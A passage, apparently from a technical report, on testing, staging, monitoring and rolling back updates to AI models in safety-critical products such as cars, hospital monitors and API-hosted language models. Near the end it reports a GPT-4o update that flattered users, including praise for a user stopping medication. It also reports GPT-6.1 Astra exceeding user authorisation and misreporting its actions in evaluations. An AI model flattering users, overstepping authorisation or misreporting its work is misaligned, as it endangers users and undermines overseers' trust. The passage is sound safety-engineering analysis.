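Training can then use any method. Whenever it moves a weight outside its limits, the software returns the weight to the nearest limit. In the example, if training raised w₁ to 1.25, the software would set it to 1.1. If the model has to keep its performance on several earlier tasks, the weights have to stay where the boxes for all those tasks overlap.

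The guarantee doesn't depend on the new training data, so it would hold even if an attacker had chosen that data. This could be very useful for automatic updating, because the software would not have to prove the same requirement again for each candidate. But the guarantee covers only the old task, and a model that never changes also satisfies it, so developers still have to test whether the update achieved anything.

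### What the experiments found

In one experiment, a small network learned to recognise handwritten digits, two new digits at a time. The network had two convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in an image, and one further layer. In the hardest version, it had to distinguish all the digits seen so far. Its accuracy was competitive with that of established methods for preventing forgetting, but fell as the number of digits grew.

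The guarantee can severely limit learning. In a separate test with two tasks involving digits, accuracy on the second task was only 20% when the software chose the box without guidance. Keeping the weights that mattered most for the first task constant raised the best result to 39%. When the software used a small sample of data from the second task to choose the box, accuracy reached 73%, though it varied a lot between runs.

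A manufacturer planning to support a new scanner could provide such a sample, but it would not have one for drift that nobody had predicted.

The method also works less well on large networks. The calculated ranges get wider with each layer, until they include outputs that no model in the box could produce. To keep the guarantee, the software has to limit the early layers so tightly that they hardly change.

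For a test on small photographs, the researchers therefore used ResNet18, a network with about 11 million weights, but after the first task they updated only its last layer, which holds less than a thousandth of the weights. They also trained only one layer on top of fixed language models in tests on detecting hate speech and on classifying text in several languages as positive, neutral or negative. Those tests gave useful guarantees on the original task, sometimes with slightly lower accuracy on the new one. They show that the method can work with a large model if most of it stays the same.

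### Comparing two networks and reusing a proof

If the candidate already exists, engineers can try to prove how far its outputs could differ from the current model's. Calculating the difference directly helps them do this.

Suppose the current model computes 2.0x₁ − 1.0x₂ and the candidate computes 2.1x₁ − 1.1x₂, with both inputs between 0 and 1. The current model's output ranges from −1 to 2, and the candidate's from −1.1 to 2.1. From those ranges alone, the outputs could differ by as much as 3.1. But subtracting the current formula from the candidate's gives 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂, so the outputs never differ by more than 0.1 on the same inputs.

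Engineers can reuse an earlier proof about the current model by proving a limit on how much the candidate's output differs from the current model's. For example, if they have already proved that the current model's output stays at least 0.3 above the braking threshold for a certain set of inputs, and they prove that the two outputs differ by at most 0.1 on those inputs, the candidate's output must stay at least 0.2 above the threshold.

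The calculation works best when the two networks have the same structure and nearly the same weights, as after light fine-tuning or a small reduction in numerical precision. Retraining from scratch can produce very different weights, and the bound may then be too wide to be useful. In a deep network, a small difference in an early layer can also grow as it passes through later ones.

Network size limits formal verification more generally. According to the National Academies, existing methods for proving that a network resists certain attacks do not scale to large, deep networks. Engineers therefore have to test those networks instead.

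### What a proof leaves out

A correct proof can still cover the wrong property. The experiments in *Provably Safe Model Updates* guaranteed only average accuracy across a data set, so each subgroup would need its own guarantee.

Some requirements are hard to express mathematically. The National Academies give the example of specifying that an image contains a car. Engineers can specify that small pixel changes must not change the answer, but that requirement does not cover snow on a stop sign or a vehicle partly hidden behind a bus.

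Unforeseen inputs are another gap. The guarantee for a box of weights applies to new cases from the same source as the test cases, so a drift in the inputs can invalidate it even if the weights stay inside the box. A detector could warn the operator of unfamiliar inputs, but estimates of its accuracy assume that the unfamiliar examples in the test resemble those that appear later. The National Academies point out that nobody can check this assumption before deployment.

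A proof about a car's driving model alone doesn't establish that the car is safe, because the rest of the system can fail too. Suppose the old model makes 100 dangerous errors in a simulated test, and a separate safety monitor catches 95 of them. An update cuts the errors to 20, but they are subtler, and the monitor catches only 10. The number of uncaught errors has risen from 5 to 10, even though the driving model itself is much safer.

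Strigini (2025) shows how much a small doubt about a safety argument matters. Suppose engineers calculate a 1 in 10 million chance of an accident per mission, but there is a 10% chance that their argument is wrong. If it is wrong, the chance of an accident could be 1 in 100. The overall risk is then

0.9 × 0.0000001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001,

or about 1 in 1,000. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so making the calculated chance even smaller would hardly help.

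A backup argument would help much more. If other evidence limited the risk to 1 in 10,000 even when the main argument was wrong, the total would fall to about 1 in 100,000. For a similar reason, Britain's nuclear regulator asks for both proof of good engineering and independent checks, including statistical testing, according to Bishop and colleagues. Safe operation under close monitoring can also reduce the doubt about the main argument.

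### How Waymo combines the evidence

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has published guidelines for approving a new version of its driving system. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list twelve criteria, which fall roughly into four groups:

| Subject | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Engineering | System safety; cybersecurity; verification and validation |
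| Driving | Collision avoidance; predicted collision rates; obstructing traffic; obeying road rules; interactions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists; situations with a high risk of serious injury |
| Known problems | The worst plausible effects of bugs; management of unresolved risks |
| Operation | Monitoring the service and responding to new risks |

Waymo's driving criteria include a collision-avoidance test, which puts the candidate in situations where another road user creates a conflict and compares it with a reference, such as a model of an attentive, sober human driver. Each group of situations has its own minimum score. To predict collision rates, Waymo combines real and simulated collisions and near misses, then compares the prediction with figures for human drivers. It also looks for signs that the candidate is worse than earlier releases.

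Waymo's reviewers combine tests of the candidate with data from earlier approved versions, where that data is still relevant to how the candidate behaves. How much they rely on the older data can depend on how much has changed. The guidelines contain no formula for this, so Waymo's experts have to use their judgment to decide how much weight to give the older data, which the Bayesian methods are meant to calculate.

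The expert responsible for each test method writes a report on the candidate. A committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation, and a safety board decides whether to approve the candidate. The board also approves the targets before the evaluation begins. A separate team writes the safety case, in which it examines whether the approval process is sound.

No criterion automatically takes priority, and Favarò and colleagues say that one poor result seldom determines the outcome. Still, single events have blocked entire deployments. This flexibility lets the board act on a serious concern that no score captures, as OpenAI failed to do with its testers' doubts about GPT-4o. It could also let good results in one area outweigh a bad result in another, which a rule requiring every subgroup to pass would prevent.

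The board can approve a candidate with conditions, such as excluding dense fog, limiting total mileage, allowing more driving in some cities than others, or requiring a gradual release. A mileage limit is useful when the evidence about rare crashes is weak. For example, if the evidence shows only that serious crashes happen less than once in 5 million miles, a limit of 500,000 miles keeps the expected number of serious crashes below 0.1 until the next review. This resembles the confidence horizon, in which a period of safe operation justifies a limited amount of further operation.

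Favarò and colleagues, who work for Waymo, caution that the twelve criteria are not sufficient without the company's wider safety processes. Waymo (2025) also acknowledges that the industry has not agreed on how to decide when a driverless car is ready. The guidelines contain no numerical targets, so an outsider cannot tell how poor a result must be to stop a release.

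## Trial on live inputs, staged rollout and rollback

The tests described so far use stored cases, calculations and the records of earlier versions. A candidate that passes them can still fail in a working hospital or car, where the inputs are new and people act on the outputs. Developers can look for such failures in four steps. Nobody relies on the candidate in the first step, and more people rely on it in each later one.

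| Step | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Example of a rule that stops the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Crashes, slow answers, unfamiliar live inputs | Anything caused by acting on the outputs | The models disagree on 8% of live cases, but disagreed on only 5% in the tests |
| First small group | Common faults, users' first reactions | Rare events, conditions the group never meets | One dangerous event |
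| Wider stages | Less common events, differences between sites | Very rare or slow harm | Ten dangerous events in 50,000 uses |
| Monitoring after full release | Rare events, seasonal problems, drift | Harm that nobody records | A running score of dangerous events crosses its limit |

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the candidate model receives the same live inputs as the current model, but only the current model's outputs reach people or machinery. Software records what the candidate would have done. The candidate needs its own computing capacity so it cannot slow down the current model. It must also have no connection to alarms or brakes.

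A shadow trial can reveal problems that don't appear in a tidy test set, such as a laboratory result that arrives an hour late. It can also show whether the live cases resemble the test cases, even before anyone knows the right answers. In the earlier cancer example, the two models disagreed on 5% of all scans but on 8% of scans from the older scanner. A hospital that owned only the older scanner would see about 80 disagreements in 1,000 scans, instead of the 50 the manufacturer expected. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, so the manufacturer should stop and investigate.

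Shadow mode misses effects that appear only when the model's outputs change what happens next. For example, a model might correct a furnace's temperature once a minute. If the temperature is x degrees above its target, the model changes it by −g·x. The current model uses g = 0.5, which halves the error every minute. A faulty candidate with g = 2.1 would turn an error of x into x − 2.1x = −1.1x, which is 10% larger and in the opposite direction.

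During the shadow trial, the current model keeps the furnace within 0.1 °C of its target, so the two models' corrections never differ by more than (2.1 − 0.5) × 0.1 = 0.16 °C. This difference looks harmless, but if the candidate takes control when the error is 0.1 °C, the error grows by 10% a minute and reaches nearly 12 °C after 50 minutes.

Chen and colleagues similarly criticize tests on stored data, which can measure accuracy but cannot guarantee that a machine stays stable under the updated model's control. Developers can partly fill this gap by connecting the candidate to a simulator that responds to its outputs, though this helps only to the extent that the simulator reacts like the real machine. In Chen and colleagues' tests on a simulated metal printer, their method followed the target more closely and broke fewer operating limits than the alternatives they tried.

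Prevented emergencies distort shadow results too. If the current ward monitor's alarm leads staff to prevent an emergency, a candidate that gave no alarm for that patient appears to have been right. A candidate can therefore score better in a shadow trial by missing patients whom the current model helps to save. Patients whom only the candidate flagged provide better evidence, because nobody acted on its warning. But the trial can't show whether nurses would respond to those extra alarms or start ignoring them.

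### The first small group

The developers next install the candidate on a few systems and let people rely on it. *Safe Software Deployment* (2024), a guide from the American agencies CISA and FBI and Australia's ACSC, recommends that a company's own staff use new software first where that is appropriate. A small group of customers then receives it, which engineers call a canary release. A carmaker can start with its employees' cars, but a ventilator manufacturer would need a hospital with spare machines and extra staff to watch the patients.

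The group should cover the conditions in which the update could fail. The guide lists differences in hardware, firmware, network speed and geography. For an AI model, the conditions also include patient groups, lighting and weather. Volunteers who like trying new features are easy to recruit but may not use the product as other people do. The timing of a trial can also leave out conditions. For example, driving software tested during the summer holidays would encounter few school buses.

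A small group is good at revealing faults that affect many systems, and poor at revealing rare ones. Suppose the current model causes a dangerous event once in 10,000 uses and the update raises this to three. The chance that a first stage of 5,000 uses sees none is

(1 − 0.0003)⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ e^(−1.5) ≈ 22%.

More than a fifth of such updates would therefore pass the first stage with a clean record. A clean record would also be only weak evidence in the update's favour, because a model that still caused one event in 10,000 uses would get through the stage without an event 61% of the time.

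The next table compares several stopping rules. It assumes that events are independent and that the developers know the current rate.

| Uses in the stage | Stop at | Chance of stopping an update that leaves the rate unchanged | Chance of stopping the harmful update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 event | 39% | 78% |
| 5,000 | 2 events | 9% | 44% |
| 20,000 | 5 events | 5% | 71% |
| 50,000 | 10 events | 3% | 93% |

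In a first stage, pausing the rollout to investigate after one event is reasonable, even though a good update has a 39% chance of triggering a pause. If the investigation clears the update, the manufacturer has lost only some time. Later stages need a higher limit, or almost every good update would trigger a pause.

### Wider stages

With the last rule in the table, the harmful update would typically cause its tenth dangerous event after about 33,000 uses. The current model would have caused about three over the same number of uses, so the trial causes roughly seven extra events. If the product has a million uses a month, releasing the update everywhere at once would cause 200 extra events in the first month. Staging limits the harm, but some people are still harmed, so it cannot replace the earlier tests.

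Each rollout stage has to last long enough for harm to show, however many uses it covers. A system might read fifty thousand scans in a day, but a missed tumour may take months to come to light. Developers should also compare updated systems with those not yet updated over the same dates. If flu fills the hospitals in January, emergencies rise under both versions, and developers who compared January with December would wrongly blame the update. The tolerances and statistical tests for accepting an update apply here as well.

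Software can safely pause a rollout by itself, and the agencies' guide suggests an automatic breaker or an emergency stop button for this. Letting software widen the rollout by itself is riskier, because a lack of alerts may only mean that the monitoring has failed. Before each wider stage, somebody should at least confirm that the updated systems are reporting.

A slow rollout is harder to justify for a security fix. CISA, the FBI and ACSC warn that attackers can study a released patch to work out which vulnerability it fixes. Once the first group has the patch, every system still waiting for it may be in more danger than before. A manufacturer can shorten the stages for such a fix, but running it for even an hour on a few varied systems would catch a fault that crashes them all.

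### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers running its Falcon sensor, a program that detects attacks. More than 8 million systems began crashing and restarting in a loop, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The file contained rules written by engineers for recognising suspicious behaviour, not an AI model update. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) states that these rules are separate from the sensor's AI. But a company could easily release a model in the same way, with an automated check followed by installation everywhere.

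The rules match patterns against inputs that the sensor collects from the computer. The definition file for this type of rule listed 21 inputs, but the sensor supplied only 20. The automated validator used the same definition, so it checked rules as if there were 21. Nobody noticed the mismatch because every earlier rule of this type, and all 12 of CrowdStrike's automated test cases, had a wildcard in the 21st position. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to read the missing input.

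One of the two rules released on 19 July had a real pattern in that position. The validator passed it, the sensor tried to read a 21st input that did not exist, and Windows crashed. The validator had only compared the rule with a description of the sensor. Running the rule inside a real sensor would have exposed the mismatch.

According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the rules without that test because it trusted the validator, the results of a stress test it had run in March, and the success of four earlier rules of the same type. Those successes were weak evidence about the new rule because none of the earlier rules had used the 21st input.

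The file reached so many computers because CrowdStrike did not release this kind of content in stages. Its AI models were better protected because they shipped only with new versions of the sensor, which went first to CrowdStrike's own staff and then to early adopters. Customers could also choose to stay one or two sensor versions behind, but that setting did not apply to the rules.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that connected later, but those already stuck in a restart loop could not reliably download a fix. Ten days after the release, about 99% of the sensors were online again. Releasing the file to 100 computers first would probably have revealed the fault within minutes, since the sensor crashed the next time Windows sent it a notification of the relevant type.

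CrowdStrike then made changes at several points, so that a similar mistake would have to get past more than one of them:

- The software that builds the sensor checks that the number of inputs matches the definition.
- The sensor checks that an input exists before reading it.
- Tests use a real pattern in every position, and CrowdStrike tests every new rule.
- New rules go to a small group first, then to wider groups, with a waiting period after each.

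CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) reports that by July 2025 the sensor could also detect a crash loop and put the system into a safe mode. Customers could set separate schedules for test machines and critical systems, or lock a system to one version of the rules. A hospital that keeps a version locked for too long, however, misses the protection that updates provide. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) now requires security companies in its partner programme to release updates gradually and monitor the results.

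### Monitoring after full release

Some faults are too rare or too seasonal for any trial stage, so the comparison has to continue once every system has the update. One standard method is a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a running score that rises when events come faster than expected. To detect a rise from one to three dangerous events per 10,000 uses, the score works like this:

1. Start at zero.
2. Add ln 3, or about 1.1, for each dangerous event.
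3. Subtract 2 for every 10,000 uses, spread evenly, but never let the score fall below zero.
4. Raise an alarm if the score reaches a preset limit, such as 4.

At the old rate, every 10,000 uses add an average of 1.1 to the score and subtract 2, so it stays near zero. At the tripled rate, the score rises by about 1.3 per 10,000 uses and reaches the limit of 4 after roughly 30,000 uses. A higher limit causes fewer false alarms but delays detection of a real problem.

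The score counts only recorded events, and a rise doesn't show whether the update or something else caused it. Keeping a few systems on the old version for a while would help identify the cause, provided the old version is still safe to use. The agencies' guide advises companies to investigate near misses as if they were real incidents, which provides more events to monitor.

According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how its driverless taxis predicted the behaviour of other road users. An older feature made the taxis move out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a taxi that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the taxi then drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

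Waymo had deployed the release widely by mid-September, and its monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. They released a fix to all 3,067 affected vehicles in stages between 5 and 17 November. Waymo linked the fault to 12 traffic citations but no collisions. A test of the new prediction method alone could have shown an improvement and missed the problem, because the harm came from the method's effect on another part of the system.

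The fix then needed monitoring. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining incidents involving Waymo cars and school buses in Austin, Texas, including two in January 2026. Coglianese reported in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) that the US road safety regulator began reviewing whether the fix was adequate in November 2026. Most of the incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo said every car had the fix. The regulator has not determined their cause, so the later incidents may come from a different fault.

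Like any other update, a fix needs an acceptance criterion. By the 3/n rule, a car must encounter about 3,000 stopped school buses without a violation to show with 95% confidence that it wrongly passes fewer than 1 in 1,000. Simulation and closed test tracks can provide many of these encounters before the fix reaches the road, if the simulated buses and traffic are realistic enough.

### Installing the new version

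An update can also do harm while it installs, so a car should be parked, an infusion pump disconnected from the patient, and a plant in a planned shutdown. Some equipment is never idle, such as a monitor in a full intensive care unit. Staff need to move the patient to a spare monitor before the installation, and a remote server should not be able to start it without their agreement.

Engineers commonly give the device two storage areas. The device runs the old version from one while it writes the new version to the other, then checks the new version's signature and restarts into it. If the restart fails, a small separate program starts the old version again. That program must not depend on the software that the update replaces, or the same fault could disable both.

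A successful restart does not show that the safety functions work. Before anyone relies on the device, staff or software should:

- confirm the version of the model, thresholds and preprocessing code
- feed in a test signal that must trigger an alarm, and check that the alarm sounds and reaches the nurses' station
- test the emergency stop, manual override and backup power
- check that the device has kept its settings for this patient or site
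- put the device to sleep, wake it and repeat the most important tests

If any of these fails, the device stays out of use until the old version is back and has passed the same tests.

During a staged rollout, different systems run different versions, so a patient who moves between wards may get a different risk score from each monitor. Updating a whole ward at once and showing the version on the screen makes this less confusing. Choosing the wards at random keeps the comparison between versions fair, although patients on the same ward are not independent because they share staff and routines. The log should record which version produced each output, because otherwise the results can't be separated by version later.

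Versions that exchange data also need testing together. If an updated robot sends its position in a new format, one that hasn't been updated in the same warehouse may misread it. Developers can avoid this by making sure every robot can read both formats before any robot sends the new one. They should also test updating from much older versions, because a device that has been switched off for months may skip several releases.

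### Tesla's release of October 2021

On the evening of 23 October 2021, Tesla released new software to drivers testing its Full Self-Driving (Beta) driver-assistance system. By the next morning, some of them were reporting false collision warnings and sudden automatic braking. Unexpected braking is dangerous because the car behind may not stop in time.

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) traces the fault to a loss of communication between two chips when a car woke from a standby mode in which one chip had been asleep. The neural networks that analysed video on that chip then ran irregularly and gave wrong speeds for nearby vehicles, which could trigger the brakes. The fault might not have shown up in a test of the networks on stored video, or in a check straight after installation if both chips were awake.

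Tesla responded within hours. It cancelled the update on cars that had not installed it. On affected cars, it switched off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, restored an earlier version, or did both. Engineers reproduced the fault by Sunday evening and tested a corrected version overnight. On Monday morning, they began installing it and switching the safety functions back on.

On Tuesday Tesla decided to recall the software, which here meant formally reporting a defect it had already largely repaired over the air. When Tesla first filed the report on 29 October, all but 17 of the 11,704 cars had the correction. An amended filing in December raised the total to 11,728 cars and showed that all had been repaired. Tesla knew of 39 customer reports that were or might be related, and of no crashes or injuries. It planned to mail the letters to owners on 28 December, two months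 after the fix.

Limiting the release to beta testers kept the fault from reaching most Tesla drivers, but an even smaller first stage might have been enough to reveal it. Thirty-nine reports from 11,728 cars is about one per 300 cars. If each report came from a different car, a group of 1,000 cars would have had about a 96% chance of producing at least one report over the same two days, compared with 28% for a group of 100.

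### When rollback is unsafe

Tesla's quick response also created a risk, because cars with automatic emergency braking switched off lacked that protection until the correction arrived. Braking falsely and failing to brake are both dangerous, and Tesla had to choose which to risk before it knew the cause. Restoring the old version avoids that choice only if the old version still works properly in the current system.

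If an update changes how data is stored, the old software may misread that data after a rollback. For example, if the new version of an infusion pump records doses in micrograms and the old version used milligrams, the old software could read a dose of 500 micrograms as 500 milligrams, a thousand times too much. A rollback can also leave the old model running with settings chosen for the new one. In the ward monitor example, the candidate needed its alarm threshold lowered from 60 to 42. If a rollback restores the old model but leaves the threshold at 42, the alarm will sound for many patients who are in no danger, and nurses may start to ignore it.

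Users' habits change too. The updated version of the FDA's hypothetical alarm software predicts instability before it begins. After six months with it, nurses may have learned that a patient with no alarm is likely to stay stable for a while. The old version sounds only once a patient is already unstable, so after a rollback nurses can no longer infer this from the absence of an alarm. Staff need notice before the rollback takes effect, as they did before the update, and the hospital may need extra checks on patients until staff have readjusted.

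The longer an update has been in use, the more likely a rollback is to cause problems. For example, a hospital may have bought sensors that only the new version supports. A manufacturer should therefore state how long rollback remains possible and what it will do after that.

The alternatives are to switch off part of the system, restrict where it operates, or release a correction quickly. Waymo restricted its taxis in 2026 after finding that they might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. While it worked on a permanent fix, it tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps. Every affected car had these interim measures by 20 April, according to NHTSA. A hospital can't stop treating patients the way a taxi company can suspend trips in heavy rain, so it needs staff who can still do the work when a monitor's AI fails.

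CISA, the FBI and ACSC recommend writing a recovery plan in advance and rehearsing it regularly. They say the plan should include checks that a rollback has worked and safeguards against data loss. For a model update, the rehearsal should include installing the new version, using it long enough to create new records and settings, and then going back to the old version. Testing the old version on a freshly wiped device would miss the dose and threshold errors described above.

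## Models that a supplier updates remotely

In the cases covered so far, the manufacturer or operator holds a copy of the model and decides when to replace it. Many products instead send inputs through an application programming interface (API) to a language model that runs on a supplier's computers, and receive its outputs. The supplier can replace the model without changing any file in the product, and the operator can't check the model file's hash because it doesn't have the file.

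Suppose a hospital's software sends doctors' notes to a model that its supplier updates remotely, and the model returns a draft list of the medicines a patient should take at home. A pharmacist checks each list and has learned which mistakes to look for. If the supplier changes the model overnight, the hospital has received an automatic update that nobody there approved. Whether this can happen depends partly on the name the software uses to request the model.

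### Fixed versions and moving names

According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each recent name for a model in the company's Claude family always refers to the same version, and a new version gets a new name. Some older Claude models also have a short name that points to the latest version.

OpenAI offers some model names that it redirects to new versions and others that stay with one version. The name chat-latest follows the model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI recommends other names for products in regular use. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that chat-latest was switched to a new version in August, October and November 2026. In January 2026, OpenAI also switched the undated name of a speech-to-text model to a version from the previous month. A clinic using the undated name for dictation would have received the new version that day, while a clinic that had specified the older version by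 date would have kept it.

Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's and other companies' models through its Azure cloud service, lets customers choose what happens. As of April 2026, its standard service had three settings:

- Upgrade when a new version becomes the default. Microsoft gives at least two weeks' notice of a new default for OpenAI's models.
- Upgrade when the current version retires.
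- Never upgrade automatically. When the version retires, the product gets error messages until somebody chooses another.

The hospital should probably choose the last setting. An error message is inconvenient, but staff will notice it and write the list themselves. With either of the other settings, lists would keep arriving from a model the hospital might not have tested. If a model does work that nobody can do by hand, a tested replacement would need to be ready before the retirement date.

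### Retirement and forced migration

A fixed version gives the operator time to test its successor, but suppliers don't keep old versions running indefinitely.

| Supplier | Minimum notice before retirement |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months for most models, three for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews |
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models |

OpenAI may shorten its notice periods for safety or legal reasons. It is due to shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, 16 months after releasing it and six months after giving notice. In October 2026, it gave customers using GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three months' notice. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 as retired on 30 November 2026, 61 days after the notice. Requests to it now fail. Amazon and Google set their own dates for the Claude models they host, so the same model may become unavailable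 at different times for different customers.

Sixty days' notice of a model's retirement may be too short for a safety-critical product. If a hospital needs four weeks to collect test cases, four weeks for pharmacists to label them and two weeks for a trial, it needs 70 days in total. It therefore has to start testing possible successors before the supplier announces a retirement date.

The recommended successor may not last long either. In July 2026 OpenAI told users of the speech-to-text model that the March 2025 version would shut down on 20 January 2027, and recommended the December 2025 version. In August it announced that the December version would shut down on 26 February 2027. A clinic that switches to the December version on the last possible day will have to switch again within 37 days.

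Fine-tuned models depend on the supplier too. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 and customers' fine-tuned versions of it on 14 January 2027. From 6 January, customers will no longer be able to fine-tune a replacement through OpenAI's self-service platform. An operator using one of these versions may have to switch to a model that it adapts only through instructions, and validate that model. This is a larger change than moving from one fine-tuned version to another.

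After a model is retired, the operator also can't roll back to it or compare later candidates with it on new cases. Before the shutdown date, the operator should run the old version on all its test cases and save the outputs. It can then compare later candidates with the old version case by case on those tests, but it will need a fixed minimum score for any cases added later. OpenAI says that some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep a model running for longer. Another option is a model with downloadable weights, which the operator can run and update itself.

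### Changes behind an unchanged name

Anthropic promises not to change the weights or configuration behind a fixed model name, but it does change the software around the model, including the router that sends requests to servers, the safety classifiers and the code that picks each word. It warns that these changes occasionally cause "minor differences in observable behavior".

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. On 5 August, the router began sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August made the problem more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. After one request went to the wrong server, the customer's follow-up requests were likely to go there too. On Amazon's service, the same fault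 never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. A separate fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

Anthropic's evaluations did not reveal these problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company began investigating in late August because user complaints were increasing. It deployed the routing fix on 4 September, a month after the fault began.

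A finished product built on a model has even more settings that can change. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to its programming tool, Claude Code, that limited the models' final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had found no harm. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the instruction after four days. In March it had lowered the tool's default reasoning effort and introduced a fault that discarded the models' earlier reasoning. These changes did not affect customers who used the same models directly through the API. An operator that can choose between a finished product and an API can avoid some unannounced changes by using the API and writing its own instructions.

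Repairs also change a model's behaviour. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed an image-processing fault in both without changing their names. It recommended that customers who use images rerun their evaluations. After a similar repair to GPT-5.4 in March, it had told customers that no action was required. If a product's alarm threshold had been set using the faulty image processing, its operator would have had good reason to retest after either repair.

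### How much behaviour changes between versions

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 in a well-known early study, *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* The model's accuracy in judging whether 500 numbers were prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. A model that always answers "prime" would score 100%, and one that always answers "not prime" would score zero, although neither can identify primes. They argued that GPT-4 had mostly switched from answering "prime" to answering "not prime", which explained much of the original drop in accuracy. Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added numbers that were not prime. On the new test, accuracy still fell from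 84% for the earlier version to 51% for the June version, little better than guessing.

The programming result had a different weakness. The June version often put formatting marks around its code, and the test counted that as a failure even if the code was correct. As Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out, this did not show a loss of ability. But a product that ran the model's answers directly would have stopped working, so its operator would still have needed to know about the change.

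To measure how often models change, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*) sent hourly requests to 189 model services from ten providers for more than four months. At six providers, they found 36 likely changes in about 31 years of combined monitoring, or slightly more than one per service per year. The rate ranged from 0.8 a year at Chutes to 2.2 at Fireworks. The method also detects changes in hardware and software, and it does not show whether the answers got better or worse.

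### What the supplier's own tests cover

Suppliers test new versions before releasing them, and OpenAI has provided one example of those tests stopping a bad update and one of them failing to. The failure came in April 2025, when OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users. The update had done well in evaluations and a user trial, but OpenAI's expert testers had doubts about it.

According to OpenAI, the flattery arose because the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One change was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes this weakened another training signal that had kept flattery in check. Testing whether users like the new version is a poor way to find this fault, because people often like being flattered.

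The effects could have been serious in a medical product. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, cites a CNN report about a user who told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking their medication and begun a spiritual awakening. The model replied, "I am so proud of you." The maker of a mental health assistant could have caught this by sending the model 50 test messages from imaginary patients who want to stop treatment and requiring it to advise each of them to talk to a clinician.

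In September 2026 OpenAI's tests led it to cancel the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model fell short on safety, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within the limits of what a user had authorised, and the other tested whether it accurately reported what it had done.

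OpenAI gave up a planned product launch over those results, so its update gate can stop a release. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits the company for this but argues that a private company should not decide whether to release a potentially dangerous model. A different company, or the same one under more commercial pressure, might have gone ahead.

Even strict testing by the supplier doesn't cover the operator's own use of the model. OpenAI's evaluations can show that a model tends to exceed its authority, but not whether it will leave a blood thinner off a hospital's medicine list. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it also changed how its API handles a field in which developers can put standing instructions. An operator that kept its safety rules in that field would have had to check that the new model still followed them.

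### A proposal for proportionate oversight

The OECD.AI article, which draws on a research brief by the Future Society, proposes external rules for such updates. It reports a study of 143 changelogs that Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI published between October 2023 and January 2025. The study found that 61.1% of updates could increase systemic risk, for example by adding features or making the model available in more places, while only 4.8% focused on safety and security. From first release to updated version, average accuracy rose by 10.2% on graduate-level questions and 32.3% on mathematical reasoning.

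The 61.1% figure refers to possible risk, and the study did not count how many updates caused harm. The study also relied on changes that suppliers chose to announce, so it would have missed faults like Anthropic's misrouted requests.

The article proposes matching the amount of scrutiny to the kind of update:

| Kind of update | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| More capability, new features or new platforms | Full risk assessment |
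| Minor performance improvements and developer tools | Simplified assessment or exemption |
| Safety improvements | Encouragement |

It also calls for clear thresholds, standard public documentation of every change, and monitoring of how updates affect behaviour.

This would concentrate effort where a supplier is most likely to create new dangers, and the documentation would help operators decide what to retest. But the supplier would have to sort updates before anyone knows their effects. The GPT-4o update added no major feature or platform, so a supplier could easily have classed it as a minor improvement and given it the lighter assessment. Safety improvements can also cause harm in a particular product. A stricter filter on questions about overdoses might protect the public but keep a poisons unit from getting answers it needs. Operators therefore can't rely on the supplier's category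 and need their own tests for any update that reaches them.

### Detecting an unannounced change

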